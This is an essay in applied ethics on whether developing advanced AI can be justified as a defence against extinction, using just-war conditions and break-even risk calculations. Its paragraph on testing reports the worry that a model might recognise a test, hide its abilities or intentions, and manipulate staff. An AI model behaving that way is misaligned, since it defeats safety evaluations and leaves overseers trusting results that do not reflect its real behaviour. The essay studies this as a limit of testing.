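A company that builds advanced AI in the hope of preventing pandemics and wars also exposes 8 billion people to danger from the AI itself. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver waiting at a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström admits that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, but he thinks the companies have more reason for restraint than the driver because they endanger far more people, nobody knows the probability of disaster, and, unlike the driver, they don't ask the people they put at risk.

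The taxi example leaves out the possibility that AI would protect people from other dangers. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who takes that possibility into account. Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter". He puts his own at 2 per cent because humanity faces so many other threats and AI might help with them. Häggström replies that such a limit cannot apply to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases.

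Other writers disagree about whether imposing such a risk is wrong in itself. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that being able to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad human-level abilities, is not enough to justify creating it. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a forum essay, holds that the risk of extinction is enough for most people to see building AGI as aggression. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people also endanger others when they drive to work or pass on the flu.

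Several writers have applied the rules of just war to solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space and, like AI, would affect everyone. Floyd (2023), in *Solar Geoengineering*, includes a success condition among her requirements for using it. None of these works applies the success condition to AI, so applying it here is an inference from the ethics of defence.

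### Whether building AI is defence

Self-defence usually involves an attacker, and a natural pandemic has none. But Floyd's theory covers emergency security measures in general and does not require an attacker. She distinguishes threats that someone intends, threats that people cause unintentionally, and threats with no human cause. In her view, any of these can justify emergency measures if it is serious enough. On this approach, protecting people from a natural virus can count as defence just as much as protecting them from a bioweapon.

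It is less clear that AI companies are trying to defend anyone. They also want revenue, scientific discoveries and a lead over their competitors, and most of what they sell has nothing to do with pandemics or war. These motives may violate the requirement of right intention, but they don't make the work wrong on other grounds. For example, an engineer who diverts a trolley because he dislikes the workman on the side track still saves the five people on the main track.

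The aim matters more for deciding which benefits count. Floyd counts only the good that the just cause specifies, so a company that justified AI as protection against extinction could not also count economic growth as a benefit. A developer whose real aim was protection would also be willing to stop at software for designing vaccines, if that gave enough protection.

Some developers have a different defensive aim, to build superintelligence before someone less careful does. Häggström traces this aim through the industry's history. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. If a rival is about to build AI with a 10 per cent risk of ending humanity, a company that can build it first with a 5 per cent risk has a good defensive argument. But this argument is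 about protecting people from the rival's AI, and it would work just as well if pandemics and nuclear weapons did not exist. Success is also doubtful, since each new company added another competitor to the race.

### Harming people who are not liable

A terrorist who is making a virus may be liable to defensive harm, but almost everyone else a failed AI would kill is not. Building AI therefore needs a lesser-evil justification.

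The break-even calculation did not include this requirement, because it gave deaths caused by AI the same weight as deaths from other causes. It took the risk from pandemics and nuclear war this century to be 3.4 per cent and assumed that AI would remove a quarter of it on average, which put the limit for the AI risk at about 0.9 per cent. If harm to a bystander counts five times as much (k = 5), the limit falls to about 0.2 per cent. Even if AI were certain to remove the whole 3.4 per cent, the limit with this weighting would be about 0.7 per cent.

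These limits are far below most estimates in the debate. Ord put the risk from AI at 10 per cent, and Häggström reports that Dario Amodei put it at 10 to 25 per cent in 2023. Aaronson's limit of 2 per cent would also be too high, unless he thinks AI would remove much more risk than this.

### Whether the claim could fail

On Ord's figures, humanity has about a 97 per cent chance of surviving this century's engineered pandemics and nuclear wars without any help from AI. So if people build AI and are still alive in 2100, their survival will be very weak evidence that AI protected them. Supporters could describe every year without a disaster as a success, and nobody would be left to correct them if AI caused extinction.

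The claim therefore needs intermediate aims that could visibly fail. For example, supporters could predict that by a stated date AI will help bring a vaccine against an unfamiliar virus into mass use within six months. If the date passes without such a vaccine, they should lower their estimate of the protection AI offers. If they instead switch to a different benefit, such as better medicine or faster growth, they would have to show that it justifies the same risk of extinction.

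### How high the chance is

With the same figures, the chance that AI will save humanity from extinction this century is 0.034 × 0.25, or 0.85 per cent, which falls far short of Suárez's standard of an even chance. Applied this way, the standard would also rule out buying a fire extinguisher, since most of them never put out a fire. It is fairer to ask how likely AI would be to work if the danger arose. That chance is one in four, which is a reasonable prospect by most standards, so low odds alone are not a good objection.

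A better objection is that very little evidence supports the figure of one in four. AI models save biologists time and software can count aircraft in satellite images, but nobody has seen a superintelligent system prevent a disaster. The evidence on pandemics does not even rule out that AI would raise the risk of extinction. Estimates of the danger from AI itself are no better supported. The claim can pass if one takes the optimistic end of both ranges and fail badly if one takes the pessimistic end.

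On present evidence, the claim about AI fails the cautious rule for such ranges, since some well-supported estimates do not favour building it. Häggström likewise thinks that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system, and that they have not done so.

The physicists of the Manhattan Project faced a similar problem in 1945, when some of them worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but in a report dated 1946, after the test had gone ahead, they still called further work "highly desirable". Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but this does not show that the decision to test was right, because the physicists had to decide on the evidence they had. They could at least base their estimate on physical calculations, whereas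 estimates of the risk from AI rest largely on judgement.

### Less harmful alternatives

On Floyd's version of the success condition, an emergency measure must have a better chance of averting the threat than the less harmful alternatives. As an alternative to AGI, *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* recommends building specialised tools that people can understand and whose goals people always set. Suppose such tools would remove 40 per cent of the other risks at almost no risk of their own, while superintelligence would remove 60 per cent. Superintelligence would have the better chance of success, but it would add only about 0.7 percentage points of protection (a fifth of 3.4 per cent). With k at 5, its own risk would have to be below about 0.14 per cent.

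Waiting is another alternative. Building AI now instead of in ten years gains at most 0.35 percentage points of protection, so with k at 5, building it now meets the condition only if it adds no more than about 0.07 points of AI risk. Superintelligence compares favourably with these alternatives only if they work badly or are dangerous themselves, for example because a less careful developer would use the delay to catch up.

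### People who share both the risk and the benefit

Supporters can object that 5 is too high a value for k. Bystanders normally gain nothing from the defence that endangers them, but AI might save any of the people it might kill. McMahan's argument about threatened groups suggests that each of them could regard the attempt as made for her sake. If so, k might be close to 1, and the limit would return to about 0.9 per cent.

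This reply is right about who stands to gain, but it cannot justify AI that is more dangerous than the threats it removes. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and could remove at most a 3.4 per cent risk of extinction from other threats, it improves nobody's chance of avoiding extinction, so the reply gives no reason to lower k. In the example, the reply makes a difference only if the AI risk is already between about 0.2 and 0.9 per cent.

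Concern for future generations also brings k closer to 1. Extinction would prevent the same future lives whether AI or a virus caused it, and preventing people from existing is not killing them. If k is 5 for the 8 billion people now alive and 1 for another 80 billion future lives, the average is about 1.4. With many more future lives, it is almost exactly 1. But anyone who cares this much about future people has less reason to hurry, because a delay of ten or even 100 years hardly matters if it makes their existence more likely.

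The risks and benefits of an early launch also differ from person to person. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the AI risk from 10 to 5 per cent. A healthy ten-year-old in a rich country has well under a 1 per cent chance of dying in that time, so waiting greatly improves her prospects. An 85-year-old would probably die before the delayed launch and lose any chance of a longer life. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. He says people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure, so he thinks giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier date. He also notes that those who carry out a successful launch may gain disproportionate profit and glory, and that the leading country may benefit more than others.

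The child does not benefit from launching now instead of later, so her share in the eventual benefits does not justify imposing the extra risk on her. To justify it, one would have to argue that the older person's need outweighs the child's claim.

### Deaths that AI might prevent

Bostrom's case for accepting the risk rests on ordinary deaths. He answers the slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, by saying that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. In his simplest model, the average person loses 40 years of life if AI fails and gains 1,360 if it succeeds. Launching is then worthwhile at any AI risk below about 97 per cent. Giving deaths caused by AI five times the weight (raising k from 1 to 5) lowers that limit only to about 87 per cent. The weighting matters more if medicine improves more modestly. If success added only 20 years of life, the same change in k would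 lower the limit from 33 to 9 per cent.

This is a serious argument for developing AI, and deaths from ageing should not be dismissed just because nobody intends them. But it supports a different claim from the one about extinction. It also assumes that extra years of life can make up for a death that people did not agree to risk.

Imagine a drug that immediately kills one person in ten and gives everyone else an extra 50 years of healthy life. Someone who expected to live another 40 years could now expect, on average, to live another 81, and some people would choose to take it. A scientist who secretly put it in the water supply would still wrong the people who died, even though the drug raised everyone's life expectancy.

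### Consent and the surgery analogy

A surgeon needs her patient's consent as well as favourable odds before she may operate. The patient can ask questions, refuse, or wait for a better surgeon. The surgeon may operate without consent if the patient is unconscious and would otherwise soon die, but most of the people whom AI endangers can say what they want.

Häggström doubts that the medical rule can apply to a whole society. If everyone had a veto, one person could stop any large engineering project, but without vetoes some people would bear the risk without having consented. He therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed, and he wrote in 2025 that no such process existed. In his reply to Bostrom, he also considers the argument that most people are confused about what they really want and would favour an early launch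 if they thought clearly. He calls this paternalism and rejects it when everyone could die as a result.

Floyd denies that emergency measures need the consent of the people they are meant to protect. She thinks that, pacifists aside, anyone with a decisive reason to refuse can point to a missing just cause, a poor chance of success or disproportionate harm, all of which other conditions already cover. She adds that consent protects the person who acts more than the people affected, because those who agreed have little ground for complaint if things go badly.

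Her argument is plausible for a measure that clearly meets the other conditions. It is less convincing for AI, because people can agree about the odds and still disagree about whether a longer life is worth a given risk of dying soon. Whether surgery is a good idea depends largely on the patient's own attitude to that trade-off.

Even majority consent might not be enough. Parry holds that the benefit to people who validly refuse a defence cannot help justify it. Suppose 60 per cent of people consent to AI and 40 per cent refuse. Let k be 1 for those who consent and 5 for those who refuse, and count only the benefit to those who consent. The benefit falls to 0.6 of what it was, while the average weight of the harm is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5, or 2.6. A break-even risk of 0.9 per cent then falls to about 0.2 per cent, almost the same as if nobody had consented or refused. If 90 per cent consented,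 it would be nearly 0.6 per cent.

Supporters of AI could answer that a fair vote binds the people who lose it, as it does when a country decides to build nuclear power stations. If that is true even when the decision could kill everyone, majority support could justify building AI to a much greater extent. But the vote would have to include people in countries that are not developing AI, and someone would have to represent children.

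### Pessimists, pioneers and testing

Uncertainty about expert forecasts does not favour building AI, although experts may be too pessimistic about it, as many were about Ukraine's defence in 2022. To accept an AI risk of 0.9 per cent, people must be more than 99 per cent confident that AI will not end humanity. Friedman found overconfidence among officials, which is a reason to distrust such near-certainty. A mistake about AI could also cause extinction, which nobody can reverse, whereas a country that overestimates its chances in a war can still surrender later.

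A strict condition might also seem to forbid most pioneering research, since inventors rarely know at the start whether their ideas will work. Decker is right that the possibility of killing someone cannot be a sufficient objection. Häggström agrees that some risks are too small to matter, and says he would not object to an AI release with a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of ending civilisation. They disagree about how large the risk is and how much is acceptable.

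The sliding scale permits much pioneering research. Suppose a vaccine trial has a one in 1,000 chance of killing each of 100 volunteers, and the vaccine would save a million people if it worked. Even with k at 5, the trial needs only a one in two million chance of success. Most research endangers few people, and many of those are volunteers. The condition becomes demanding when an experiment could kill everyone, but very little research could do that.

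Developers can also improve the odds by running a finished AI system in a restricted setting to see how it behaves before they deploy it. Geoengineering is harder to test. Milgrim (2026) explains in *Geoengineering as Defensive War* that people can study the regional and global effects of putting sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere only by computer modelling or by doing it at full scale.

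Bostrom models this as a policy that depends on test results. At the start, the risk may be anything from 1 to 99 per cent. Developers run a new test each time safety work reduces the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the remaining risk. They keep working until the results are good enough to launch. The best policy usually involves a short delay, which is longer when the system turns out to be dangerous. Bostrom notes that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

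Such tests are a less harmful alternative to launching at once, so the necessity condition requires them. But they may not be sensitive enough. Bostrom says they usually cannot distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk, and the limits for protecting humanity from extinction are below 1 per cent. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent, a system would have about a 35 per cent chance of passing ten independent tests in a row.

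Häggström has more basic doubts about companies' tests. No finite number of tests can cover every situation that a model will meet. A model that recognises a test might hide its abilities or intentions, so developers can rely on the results only if they already know that it will not deceive them. Testing also exposes the company's staff to the model, which might manipulate them. These are strong reasons to doubt that passing a test proves a system safe, but a system that behaves dangerously in a test still gives developers good reason not to launch it.

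### What would make the claim pass

The table shows the highest AI risk at which building AI would be justified under different assumptions. In every row except the second, AI removes a quarter of the other risks on average.

| Situation | Limit if k is 1 | Limit if k is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Other risks are 3.4% this century, and the alternative is never to build AI | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| The same, but AI is certain to remove all the other risks | 3.4% | 0.7% |
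| Other risks are 3.4% this century, and the alternative is to build equally safe AI in ten years | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Other risks are 30% this century, and the alternative is never to build AI | 9.7% | 1.9% |

The claim would pass if convincing evidence showed that the AI risk was below the relevant limit, provided that no safer alternative offered similar protection. Evidence that the other risks were much larger than Ord thinks would also make it pass. If the AI risk is 10 per cent and AI would remove a quarter of the other risks, those risks would have to total about 31 per cent for the claim to pass with k at 1, or 80 per cent with k at 5. Proof that delay makes AI more dangerous would rule out the main alternative, but the AI risk would still have to be below the limit that applies when the alternative is never building AI.

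Some moral premises would also make the claim easier to accept. Someone who thinks causing a death is no worse than failing to prevent one can set k at 1, and someone willing to act on a best guess when the evidence is poor need not wait for every credible estimate to agree. Even with these premises, the claim would still fail on Ord's figures, because his estimate of the AI risk is larger than all the other risks combined. Counting longer lives as part of the benefit could reverse that result, but it would change what the claim is about.

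The claim could also meet the condition in an emergency. Suppose someone has released a virus with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone within a year, and only a finished AI system might stop it, with a one in four chance of success. With k at 5, using the system would be justified if its own risk was below 4 per cent. Developers would need to have built and tested it before the virus appeared. This gives some support to Bostrom's proposal to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause before full deployment, but only if developers can keep a finished system safely contained during the pause.
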